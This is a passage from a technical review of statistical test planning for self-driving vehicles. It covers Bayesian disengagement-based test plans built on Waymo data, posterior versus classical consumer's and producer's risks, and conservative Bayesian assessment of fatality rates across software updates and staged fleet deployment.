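Zheng and colleagues give the three unknown parameters nearly flat priors, update these with the Waymo data by Bayes' theorem, and draw 1,001 sets of values from the posterior. Each set defines a growth curve that is plausible given the data. The 1,001 curves serve as the prior for the next test.

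### Three probabilities for every plan

A plan in this scheme specifies the number of vehicles, the number of days each one drives, and the number of allowed failures, c. If the failure rate is constant, the first two matter only through their product.

Let T be the total in vehicle-days, λ the number of disengagements per vehicle-day, and π(λ) the prior. P(pass | λ) is the acceptance probability at rate λ, from the same Poisson formula as before. Zheng and colleagues calculate three quantities:

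Average acceptance probability = ∫ P(pass | λ) π(λ) dλ

Posterior consumer's risk = ∫ over λ ≥ λ₁ of P(pass | λ) π(λ) dλ ÷ ∫ P(pass | λ) π(λ) dλ

Posterior producer's risk = ∫ over λ ≤ λ₀ of [1 − P(pass | λ)] π(λ) dλ ÷ ∫ [1 − P(pass | λ)] π(λ) dλ

The average acceptance probability is the chance that the vehicle passes, averaged over the prior distribution of its rate. The posterior consumer's risk is the probability that a vehicle that passes has an unacceptable rate. The posterior producer's risk is the probability that a vehicle that fails has an acceptable rate.

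The integrals usually have no exact solution, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Turn each of the 1,001 draws into a failure rate per vehicle-day.
2. For each rate, calculate the Poisson probability of c or fewer failures in T vehicle-days. The mean of these probabilities is the average acceptance probability.
3. Add up the passing probabilities of the draws at or above λ₁, and divide by the total for all draws. The result is the posterior consumer's risk.
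4. Add up the failing probabilities of the draws at or below λ₀, and divide by the total for all draws. The result is the posterior producer's risk.

Suppose there are only three draws, with rates of 0.012, 0.014 and 0.017 failures per vehicle-day. The acceptable rate is 0.013, the unacceptable rate is 0.016, and the plan allows 21 failures in 1,302 vehicle-days. The probabilities of passing are 93%, 78% and 46%, so the average acceptance probability is 72%. Only the rate of 0.017 is unacceptable, so the posterior consumer's risk is 0.46 / (0.93 + 0.78 + 0.46), or 21%. Only the rate of 0.012 is acceptable, so the posterior producer's risk is 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.22 + 0.54), or about 9%.

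Zheng and colleagues describe the acceptance probability as the probability of accepting the unit given a successful test, which would always be 100%. Their formula, shown above, instead gives the probability of passing the test. They also shorten "posterior consumer's risk" to CR for most of the paper, although CR usually means the chance that a vehicle with the unacceptable rate passes.

### Plans for a constant failure rate

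The first set of plans is for a system that has stopped improving. Zheng and colleagues set the unacceptable rate at 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day and the acceptable rate at 0.013. They assume each vehicle drives 210 miles a day, so these rates correspond to one disengagement per 13,100 miles and one per 16,200 miles. The ratio of the two rates is 1.23, well below the usual 1.5 to 3, so a classical test would have to be long.

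They cap the posterior consumer's risk at 8.6%, without explaining the figure, and look for the best plans under that cap. The table gives three of their examples. The miles are the vehicle-days multiplied by 210.

| Vehicle-days | Allowed failures (c) | Miles | Posterior consumer's risk | Posterior producer's risk | Average acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,302 | 21 | 273,000 | 8.6% | 9.9% | 76.3% |
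| 965 | 15 | 203,000 | 8.6% | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| 687 | 10 | 144,000 | 8.6% | 18.2% | 63.7% |

The 1,302-day plan suits a producer who wants a posterior producer's risk below 10%. The 965-day plan fits a budget of 1,000 vehicle-days, and the 687-day plan suits a planner who will allow at most ten failures. The method is less precise than the decimals suggest, since with 1,001 independent draws the sampling error in the 8.6% is about 0.7 percentage points.

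All three tests are short compared with those in the RAND report. Waymo's fleet drove about 113,000 miles a month in this period and could have finished the longest test in under two and a half months. The number of vehicle-days is less realistic, because the real vehicles averaged only about 57 miles a day in their active months. At that pace, 273,000 miles would take nearly 4,800 vehicle-days.

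Posterior risks do not identify a single best plan, a drawback that Wilson and Farrow (2018) point out in *Assurance for sample size determination in binomial reliability demonstration testing*. Zheng and colleagues narrow the choice by applying Pareto dominance to the plans that meet the 8.6% cap. They compare these plans on the posterior producer's risk, the average acceptance probability and the number of vehicle-days. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one.

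A plan with 21 allowed failures and 1,400 vehicle-days meets the cap on posterior consumer's risk, but the 1,302-day plan dominates it because it allows the same number of failures, costs less, passes more vehicles and has a lower posterior producer's risk. Shortening the test improves all three criteria, but the test can be shortened only until the posterior consumer's risk reaches the cap. This leaves one plan for each number of allowed failures, c. Zheng and colleagues try every value of c from 0 to 50, so 51 plans remain.

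None of the 51 plans dominates another. The 1,302-day plan has a lower posterior producer's risk and a higher acceptance probability than the 965-day plan, but it takes 337 more vehicle-days, so the planner has to decide whether the improvement is worth another 71,000 miles of driving. As the number of allowed failures rises from 0 to 50, the posterior producer's risk falls from about 31% to under 2%, and the average acceptance probability rises from roughly 25% to over 90%. The longest plan takes 2,833 vehicle-days, or 595,000 miles.

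The length of the shortest plan is unclear. The paper's text gives 20 vehicle-days, but the chart's axis starts at 200, which is also the smallest total that Zheng and colleagues say they examined (ten vehicles for 20 days each). The reported acceptance probability of roughly 25% fits neither figure. At a rate of 0.014, between the two limits, a vehicle passes a zero-failure test 76% of the time after 20 vehicle-days and 6% of the time after 200. A 25% chance of passing would correspond to about 100 vehicle-days.

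### Why 57% and 8.6% are both right

A vehicle with exactly the unacceptable rate of 0.016 would average 20.8 disengagements over 1,302 vehicle-days. The plan allows up to 21, so by the Poisson formula this vehicle would pass about 57% of the time. This 57% is the consumer's risk in the ordinary sense, and it is far above the 1% to 20% typical of quality control. The published 8.6% is the probability that a vehicle is unacceptable, given that it has passed.

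The difference comes from the prior. Across all the plans that Zheng and colleagues tried, the posterior consumer's risk ranges from 0 to about 15%. It is highest for tests so lenient that nearly every vehicle passes. Passing such a test provides almost no information, so 15% must be roughly the prior probability that the rate is unacceptable. By the same reasoning, the highest posterior producer's risk, about 35%, is roughly the prior probability that the rate is acceptable. The remaining half of the prior lies between the two limits. A bell-shaped prior with these proportions is centred near 0.0138 per vehicle-day and reproduces the three acceptance probabilities in the table to within half a percentage point.

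Of 1,000 vehicle designs whose rates follow this prior, about 150 would be unacceptable. The 1,302-day test would pass 763 designs, of which about 66 (8.6%) would be unacceptable. Those 66 are about 44% of the 150 unacceptable designs. That share is lower than 57% because most of the unacceptable designs are worse than the limit.

Wilson and Farrow distinguish three definitions of each risk. The next table shows the values under each definition for the 1,302-day plan. The posterior values come from Zheng and colleagues, and the others follow from the Poisson formula and the bell-shaped prior.

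| Definition | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classical: chance of the wrong result at exactly the limit | 57% | 13% |
| Average: chance of the wrong result over all rates beyond the limit | about 44% | about 7% |
| Posterior: chance that the rate is beyond the limit, given the result | 8.6% | 9.9% |

The classical figure suits a regulator who is writing a single test for every company and does not want to rely on any company's own record. The posterior figure suits someone who accepts the prior and has to decide what to do with a vehicle that has just passed.

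The test itself contributes little to the 8.6%. A vehicle at the acceptable limit passes about 87% of the time and one at the unacceptable limit 57%, so a pass shifts the odds between those two rates by a factor of only 1.5. A classical test with both risks at 5% shifts them by a factor of 19. With no test, 15% of the imagined designs on the road would be unacceptable. Testing for 273,000 miles lowers that share to 8.6%, and the 144,000-mile plan lowers it by the same amount. The extra miles mainly reduce the number of good vehicles that fail.

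The posterior producer's risk also understates how strict the test is on developers. Of the 237 designs that fail, only about 23 have a rate at or below 0.013, which gives the published 9.9%. About 130 more have rates between 0.013 and the unacceptable rate, but neither risk includes these failures as errors. In total, nearly two-thirds of the designs that fail are better than the unacceptable rate.

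Without the prior, the test would have to be much longer. With 21 allowed failures, the vehicles would have to drive about 376,000 miles to bring the classical consumer's risk down to 8.6%, and a vehicle at the acceptable limit would then fail the test 63% of the time. Holding both classical risks to 5% would take about 3.7 million miles, more than Waymo drove in the two-year record.

### How much depends on the assumed improvement

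At 210 miles a day, Waymo's average over the two years is 0.0174 disengagements per vehicle-day, which is above the unacceptable rate of 0.016. Only 15% of the prior's weight lies above 0.016, so using this prior means assuming that the rate had fallen by the end of the record. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they reduce a growth curve to one constant rate, but they place the test after the period of reliability growth, and the published figures are consistent with a rate taken from near the end of the curve.

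If the planner instead treats the rate as constant throughout the two years, the same 224 disengagements lead to very different results for the 1,302-day plan:

| | With improvement (Zheng and colleagues) | Constant rate over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an unacceptable rate before the test | about 15% | 88% |
| Average acceptance probability | 76% | 43% |
| Posterior consumer's risk | 8.6% | 82% |

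The evidence for the improvement is weak. Hong and colleagues estimate that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. But Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the same files by month and could not distinguish the improvement from zero. They estimate that the rate fell by 2.1% a month, which would add up to about 40% over two years. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%.

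The interval is wide because Waymo's monthly counts vary about twice as much as they would under a Poisson process. Pan and colleagues suggest possible causes, including changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes. Hong and colleagues tested for differences between individual vehicles and found almost none. The two results are compatible because a month of harder routes can affect the whole fleet at once.

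Extra variation of this size would also affect the plans, because they rely on the Poisson formula. If the test counts varied twice as much as the formula assumes, a vehicle at the acceptable limit would fail the 1,302-day test about 21% of the time instead of 13%.

Waymo's vehicles may well have improved, but the two years of counts are consistent with both a large improvement and none. A planner who wants to rely on the 8.6% therefore needs other evidence of the improvement.

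Zheng and colleagues take their prior from the developer's own reports and use it both to plan the test and to judge a vehicle that passes. Wilson and Farrow object to using the same prior for both. They would let the producer's beliefs determine the length of the test, because the producer bears the cost of failing it, but would judge the result by a classical test or by a sceptical prior that gives the product only a 5% chance of meeting the target.

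Their example is an emergency generator at a nuclear power plant, which should start at least 97.5% of the time. A classical test needs 418 trial starts to give a 35% average chance of passing. Adding the records of 63 similar generators to the producer's prior reduces this to 119. When the sceptical prior is used to judge the result, the test needs 567 starts without those records and 243 with them, even though the records don't affect whether the generator passes. Another way to limit the prior's influence is to assume the worst prior consistent with what the assessor can justify.

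### Plans for a vehicle that is still improving

The second set of plans lets the disengagement rate keep changing during the test. The vehicle must now meet the limits on average over a demonstration period, the two years after the historical record, and the test takes up only the first part of that period. Five vehicles each drive 200 miles a day. The unacceptable average is 0.0132 disengagements per vehicle-day (one per 15,200 miles), and the acceptable average is 0.009 (one per 22,200 miles).

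Each draw from the prior is now treated as a whole growth curve. The simulation uses the part of the curve within the test to calculate the chance of passing, and the full two years to decide whether the vehicle counts as unacceptable. Zheng and colleagues raise the cap on the posterior consumer's risk to 13% because they expect more risk when the rate varies. One undominated plan remains for each value of c from 0 to 25, and the tests last 36 to 332 days.

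Five vehicles driving 200 miles a day each cover 1,000 miles a day together, so a 157-day test covers 157,000 miles. With 11 allowed failures, this test has a posterior consumer's risk of 12.6%, a posterior producer's risk of 14.4% and an average acceptance probability of 70.3%. For a 252-day test with 19 allowed failures, these values are 13.0%, 6.0% and 81.0%.

Algorithm 2, which sets out this calculation, appears to contain a misprint. It computes the posterior consumer's risk by dividing by the total of the failing probabilities, whereas the formula in the text correctly divides by the total of the passing probabilities. As printed, the algorithm would give values above 100% for lenient tests that almost every vehicle passes, so the published results probably come from the correct version. Anyone who programs the method should follow the formula.

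A larger difficulty is that the 157-day test covers only about a fifth of the two years, so the rest has to be extrapolated from the growth curve. Hong and colleagues publish parameters for a Gompertz curve for Waymo, which fits the record about as well as the Weibull. Extended for another two years, the Gompertz curve drops from 0.056 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.011. It averages 0.048 over the first 157 days and 0.029 over the full two years. The two-year average would thus be about 40% lower than the rate measured in the test, because of improvement that nobody had yet observed.

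The historical data cannot settle which curve to extend, because three candidates fit almost equally well. Hong and colleagues report Akaike information criterion values, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, of 2,769.7 for the Gompertz, 2,769.8 for a third curve called Musa-Okumoto, and 2,770.6 for the Weibull. But the Weibull and Gompertz curves level off, so the expected number of future disengagements is finite however long the vehicle drives, while the Musa-Okumoto curve rises without limit. A flexible curve with no fixed shape fits Waymo's record much better than all three, at 2,756.2, but it is little help in predicting future disengagements.

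### What a disengagement measures

Counting disengagements makes the test feasible, but they are an indirect measure of safety. Some happen because the automated system issues a warning, and others because the driver thinks it is unsafe to let the system continue. The count therefore depends on the vehicle, how cautious the drivers are, and when the company tells them to take over.

A small change in these habits can decide whether a vehicle passes the test. Suppose a vehicle has the unacceptable rate of 0.016, and the company instructs its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which reduces takeovers by a quarter. The measured rate falls to 0.012, and the chance of passing the 1,302-day plan rises from 57% to 93%. The vehicle drives as it did before, and the later interventions may be more dangerous. The same could happen without any instruction if drivers come to trust the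 system.

Disengagement rates also depend on the streets where the cars are tested. Zoox reported 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the same two years, about seven times Waymo's rate, but it was testing in downtown San Francisco. The reports do not separate the effects of street difficulty, driver caution and system quality.

Pan and colleagues add that disengagement counts omit hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over, and advise against pooling disengagements with collisions unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity. An update that removed dozens of harmless disengagements but introduced one rare, serious fault could lower the disengagement rate while making the vehicle more dangerous.

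For such reasons, a downward trend is weak evidence of safety. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue against basing safety decisions directly on an extrapolation of the trend, but they consider forecasts of disengagements valuable for planning. The growth model of Zheng and colleagues is easier to defend for that purpose, since a developer can use it to estimate how long a test will take or how likely the vehicle is to pass. Certifying a vehicle as safe from the same curve requires a known link between disengagements and harm.

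The plans do not supply that link. Human drivers do not disengage, so there is no human benchmark for the rate. Zheng and colleagues choose 0.016 and 0.013 without deriving them from a safety goal. The unacceptable rate is one disengagement every 13,100 miles, while RAND's benchmark for human drivers is one reported crash every 526,000 miles. If one disengagement in 40 would have ended in a reported crash without the driver, and no crashes happened in any other way, the vehicle on its own would crash about as often as human drivers do. If the share were one in ten, it would crash four times as often.

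The test is too short to measure crashes directly. Over 273,000 miles, a vehicle that matched the human rate would average about 0.5 reported crashes and have a 59% chance of none.

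## A conservative Bayesian assessment: what prior evidence is worth in miles

The disengagement plans in the previous section are short because they rely heavily on the prior. No test of practical length can demonstrate a very low failure rate unless the assessor starts with a strong prior belief. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this argument about the software in aircraft, trains and industrial plants. Its main example is the requirement that a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours.

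Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began with no view about its failure rate, which Littlewood and Strigini represent by a flat prior. The probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so after any failure-free test, the chance of an equally long failure-free period is 50%. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a vehicle that has driven 275 million miles without a death has a 50% chance of driving another 275 million miles without one, and a 9% chance of driving another 2.75 billion.

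A more informative prior can support a stronger claim, but most of the support for that claim must already be in the prior. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. One prior that leads to this conclusion already puts that chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

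The limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on what other evidence is available. Later readers often took the 1993 paper to set a fixed numerical limit, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

### The least favourable prior

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues propose a way to use the other evidence without inventing details of the prior. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and assessors often choose one because it is plausible or mathematically convenient. When a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that distribution can determine the result.

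In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, so the assessor uses a theorem to find the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

In their main example, the failure is a death and the claim is that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than the human rate, λ₁, which is RAND's 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor has two beliefs:

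- With prior confidence θ, the vehicle meets an engineering goal, ε. The goal is a hundredth of the human death rate.
- The rate cannot be below a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Suppose the vehicle drives n miles without a death. The least favourable prior consistent with these beliefs has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a record without deaths least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the human rate, because among the rates that contradict the claim, this one makes such a record most likely. Rates between the goal and the human rate get no probability because they would support the claim.

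The required distance follows from the odds. With 90% prior confidence, the odds that the vehicle is good are 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. The good vehicle has probability e^(−εn) of driving n miles without a death and the bad one e^(−λ₁n), so the record multiplies the odds by e^((λ₁ − ε)n). Setting this equal to 2.11 gives

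n = ln(2.11) / (λ₁ − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles

With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171. The logarithm of 171 is 5.14, and the distance is 476 million miles. For any confidence level C, the formula is

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (λ₁ − ε)

The next table applies it at 95% confidence. The last column gives the consumer's risk in the classical sense.

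| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer | Miles required without a death | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

RAND's classical answer, 275 million miles, is almost the same as the figure in the 50% row. The more confidence an assessor starts with, the fewer miles the test requires. In every row, the posterior consumer's risk is at most 5% if the prior confidence is justified. In the 90% row, the prior provides most of the assurance, since the test alone would pass nearly half of all vehicles that match the human death rate. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars could finish the test in that row in 3.2 years instead of 12.5.

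The required distance depends much less on the safety goal than on the assessor's confidence that the vehicle meets it. With 90% confidence that the vehicle is ten times as safe as human drivers, the distance is 76 million miles, only slightly more than with the same confidence that it is 100 times as safe. With 90% confidence that it is twice as safe, the distance is 137 million miles, still half the classical figure.

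### The cost of a death

Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose vehicle kills someone after a long record without deaths. The company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck, and asks to keep driving the same vehicle until the record supports the original claim again.

A death changes the least favourable prior. The sceptic now moves the 90% from the goal down to the floor, since a vehicle with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would almost never kill anyone. The death then counts as heavily as possible against the vehicle being good. The required distance becomes

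n = {ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] + ln(λ₁/floor)} / (λ₁ − floor)

The new term, ln(λ₁/floor), is 16.2, compared with 0.747 for the original term, and the total distance rises from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. If the death happens just after the vehicle has completed its 69 million miles, confidence in the claim drops from 95% to about 0.0002%, and the vehicle must drive another 1.49 billion miles without a death to return to 95%. A classical plan requires 275 million miles if it allows no deaths and 435 million if it allows one, so the prior reduces the distance to about a quarter if there are no deaths but more than triples it if there is one.

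Most of this distance comes from the floor. Lowering the floor by a factor of ten adds 211 million miles to the total. If the floor were as high as the goal itself, the total after one death would be 496 million miles. At a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, all the driving in the United States would cause one death every 300 years, and it is hard to believe that tyre and engine failures would cause so few. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the floor from accident statistics, which would probably let an assessor justify a higher one.

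Zhao and colleagues also compare four methods on two stricter claims, again at 95% confidence. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives more weight to very low rates.

| Method | One death; claim of at most 0.412 per 100 million miles | 43 deaths; claim of at most 0.872 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 243 million miles | 4.97 billion miles |
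| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The figures in the classical row come from RAND's formula, which gives the distance at which a vehicle with a true rate of 0.412 or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles could show that it is better than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09. The other rows give the distance needed to show that the rate is below 0.412 or 0.872, which is longer. For that test, the exact Poisson calculation gives 1.15 billion miles with one death and 6.4 billion with 43, the same as the uniform prior. The conservative method therefore requires about 3 times the classical distance after one death and 12 times after 43, rather than 16 times in both cases.

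Even so, 78.9 billion miles is extreme. A vehicle with 43 deaths over that distance would have a death rate about a twentieth of the human rate, yet its record would only just support the claim of a 20% improvement. This happens because the two-point prior allows a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, at which 43 deaths are practically impossible, and a rate of 0.872 per 100 million miles, but nothing in between, where the true rate almost certainly lies. Zhao and colleagues defend the result on public safety grounds. But after 43 deaths, the record is informative enough without a prior, and an assessor has little reason to rely on one this crude.

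The assessment becomes less pessimistic as the assessor states more prior beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lets the assessor assign probabilities to any number of ranges of the failure rate. As the ranges become narrower and more numerous, the worst-case result approaches the result from an ordinary, complete prior.

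The number of extra miles needed to offset a first death also depends on how far the vehicle has already driven, because a longer record without a death supports a stricter claim, which is harder to regain. After about 20 billion miles without a death, a first death would take roughly 66 billion more miles to offset. For still longer records, this number falls and eventually settles at 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, whatever the confidence level and the prior confidence.

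### New software and new cities

All these distances apply only if the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence, and the developer then releases version B. Zhao and colleagues add one belief to the analysis, the assessor's confidence that B's death rate is no higher than A's. The same calculation applies when one version moves from city A to city B.

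| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence in B before A's miles, worst case | Confidence in B after A's miles | Further miles for B without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 19 million |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | about 170 million |

The last distance is the published one. The formula in the paper's appendix gives 177 million.

In the bottom row, version B needs more than twice the 69 million miles that version A needed starting from zero, even though A has a clean record and B is probably no worse. This looks paradoxical, and an assessor might reasonably ask whether to discard A's record and start again.

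Starting again would take 69 million miles only if the assessor were 90% confident that B meets the goal. In this example, the assessor is 90% confident that A meets the goal and 80% confident that B is no worse than A. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about A and the 20% doubt about the update do not overlap, which leaves 70% confidence that B meets the goal. Starting from 70% confidence, B would need 194 million miles without A's record. Using A's record saves only 17 million of those miles.

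The saving is so small because A's miles can reduce only the doubt about A. The 20% doubt is that B may be as deadly as human drivers even though A is excellent. A would have a clean record in that case too, so more driving with A does not remove this doubt. Under these assumptions, B needs at least 161 million miles of its own however far A has driven. By the same formula, A's record alone can be enough only if the assessor is at least about 95.8% confident that B is no worse than A. With 99% confidence, 93 million miles with A would allow B to go into service without any test miles of its own.

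Beyond a certain point, more death-free miles for A increase the testing B needs. At 99% confidence, B needs test miles again once A has driven more than about 14 billion miles without a death. A record that long is evidence that A is far better than its goal, which raises the probability, relative to the other cases, that A is excellent but B is not. No fleet is close to that distance, so the effect matters mainly as a warning about how the worst case behaves.

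In discussing the paradox, Zhao and colleagues describe the claim as B being 100 times safer than human drivers. But their figures are for matching human drivers, and their method could not support the stronger claim however many miles B drove.

For developers, evidence about the update is worth more than extra miles on the old version. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% that B is no worse than the old version saves about 150 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulator tests before each release, libraries of regression tests for old faults, and limits on how the machine-learning components may change.

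### Where 90% confidence could come from

The figure of 69 million miles depends on 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence on the history of similar systems, on simulation, and on a separate safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. This subsystem might only detect obstacles and stop the vehicle, so it would be simple enough to verify by established methods.

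A development method's track record is unlikely to justify 90% prior confidence in a new vehicle. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no view about it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would therefore take eight successes out of eight. Success here would mean a death rate below 1.09 per 10 billion miles, and confirming that at 95% confidence for just one earlier vehicle would take 27.5 billion test miles without a death.

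Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that dangerous traffic situations can be hard for a safety subsystem to detect and resolve, and that nobody can measure a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it monitors. They also cite expensive, carefully verified software that failed badly. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

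A further problem is that RAND's human benchmark includes all road deaths, whoever was at fault. Verified software cannot stop another driver from running a red light and hitting the vehicle at speed, so even faultless software might not reduce the total to a hundredth of the human rate. Bishop and colleagues avoid this by counting only accidents that the self-driving function causes, but a comparison with human drivers would then need a benchmark that excludes the same kinds of deaths.

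A goal of two or ten times the safety of human drivers would be easier to defend and, as the earlier figures show, would still make the test much shorter than 275 million miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), a later paper on a vehicle's safety monitor, recommends formal methods for turning experts' judgements into probabilities. It accepts that the evidence may not determine a single value, and advises assessors to recalculate the result over the whole range they consider defensible. For a range from 80% to 95%, the required distance runs from 144 million miles to none.

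### What the worst case does and does not guard against

Under this method, no number of miles can support a claim that the vehicle is safer than its engineering goal. The assessor has said only that the fatality rate is probably at or below the goal, so the sceptic can always assume it equals the goal. A vehicle with that rate would average 109 deaths in a trillion miles, yet even a trillion miles without a death would give no confidence that the real rate was below the goal. The assessor can change this only by stating a further belief about lower rates.

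The guarantee also applies to only one question at a time. Suppose the assessor wants the highest expected death rate consistent with their beliefs, instead of the lowest confidence that the rate is below the human one. The least favourable prior still has two points, but the upper one is no longer fixed at the human rate and falls as the miles accumulate. After 100 million miles without a death, it is 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate.

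An assessor who used this prior to answer the original question would find both of its points below the human rate of 1.09 and conclude with certainty that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, when the correct worst-case confidence is 96.4%. The prior that is worst for confidence is also optimistic when used to estimate the expected death rate. After 275 million miles, it understates the worst case by about a third. Salako and Muhammad describe this kind of conservatism as "relative, not absolute". The worst prior is different again for the question in their 2025 paper, which is how likely the software is to handle its next m tasks without failure.

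The theorem also assumes that the model of failures is correct. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that the outcomes of successive tests are independent. Confidence at first grows almost as it would under independence, but a long enough run of successes can reduce it, because a system with a high failure rate could also produce such a run while conditions stay easy. The effect disappears if the assessor allows that the system may have no faults. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system is fault-free, and further successes never reduce confidence in it.

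Even a correct model can mislead if the record leaves out detail. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied in August 2026 repeatedly decides whether to allow the vehicle's planned action or to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. They use the same 90% prior confidence, goal and floor as before, but now per decision instead of per mile, and ask how many further correct decisions would restore 95% confidence after a single failure:

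- If the log records only that the monitor failed, the number levels off at about 9.2 billion, however long the earlier record.
- If the log also gives the type of failure, and the assessor has a separate floor for each type, the number can be about 1,000 times higher. After some 900 billion correct decisions, one failure takes about 10 trillion more to offset.
- If the log gives the type but the assessor has a floor only for the two types combined, no number is enough.

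The difference arises because, without separate floors, a sceptic may believe that a good monitor never misses a hazard and errs only by intervening needlessly. To such a sceptic, one missed hazard proves that the monitor is bad. If the log combines the two types of failure, the assessor cannot tell whether a hazard was missed, so the analysis can be dangerously optimistic even with the worst prior. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest.

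These differences are between worst cases, and assessors with more fully specified priors might find smaller ones. Salako and Muhammad also do not convert decisions into miles. But mileage records have the same weakness if they count crashes without recording their causes, because a crash of a kind the design was supposed to rule out should reduce confidence in the vehicle's safety more than an ordinary crash does.

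### Building up a fleet in stages

It is hard to prove before a vehicle enters service that it will match the human death rate. Bishop and colleagues replace this claim with a more modest one, that a fleet will probably cause no accident over a limited future period. They call the period for which confidence in this claim is high enough the confidence horizon. If the fleet causes no accident in that period, its longer record supports a longer period or a larger fleet.

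The simplest case starts from the prior probability that the design has no fault that could cause an accident. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining probability to the accident rate that makes an accident in the next period most likely, given that none has occurred so far. If the developer wants a 95% chance of no accident, a prior probability of 92% is enough for a future distance five times what the fleet has already driven. For a future distance equal to what it has already driven, 82% is enough.

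The horizon is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose five vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine or a factory, run for 24 months without an accident, completing 120 vehicle-months. The horizon is then another 600 vehicle-months, which would take the same five vehicles ten years but only about ten months if the developer adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months throughout.

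For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to believe that the software is fault-free. They use an approximation for the first 100 vehicle-months, in which the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accident in further driving. The fleet may then drive three times as far as it already has. Suppose one car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If each covers 10,000 kilometres a month, the fleet has driven 130,000 kilometres (81,000 miles), and the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months.

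These distances are much shorter than 69 million miles because the claim is much weaker. Even a car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would have a 99% chance of driving 81,000 miles without killing anyone. A single accident also removes all the confidence the method provides, and the method assumes that neither the vehicles nor their surroundings change. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold throughout the working lives of machines in mines and factories, but only for short periods between updates for cars on public roads.

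*SCSC Talk* (2022), a talk abstract on the Safe Autonomy blog, rejects this approach for public roads. It argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk, even when the developer believes the system is probably perfect. It argues that releasing updates in phases has the same flaw. It proposes building confidence step by step through the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, instead of through miles driven.

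The objection is strongest for the earliest miles. The horizon is a multiple of the miles already driven, so it is zero before the first mile, and the decision to start depends entirely on the prior. If the prior confidence of 92% is justified, the chance that the fleet will ever cause an accident through a design fault is at most 8%. But if the developer has overestimated it, other road users bear the extra risk, and the calculation will not reveal the error before an accident happens.

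## Tests that can stop early, and the cost of each error

In the staged approach of Bishop and colleagues, the assessor reviews the record repeatedly, and each accident-free period permits more driving. A classical test plan allows only one decision. Extending a zero-failure test even once after a failure, to the distance required when one failure is allowed, raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 7.6%.

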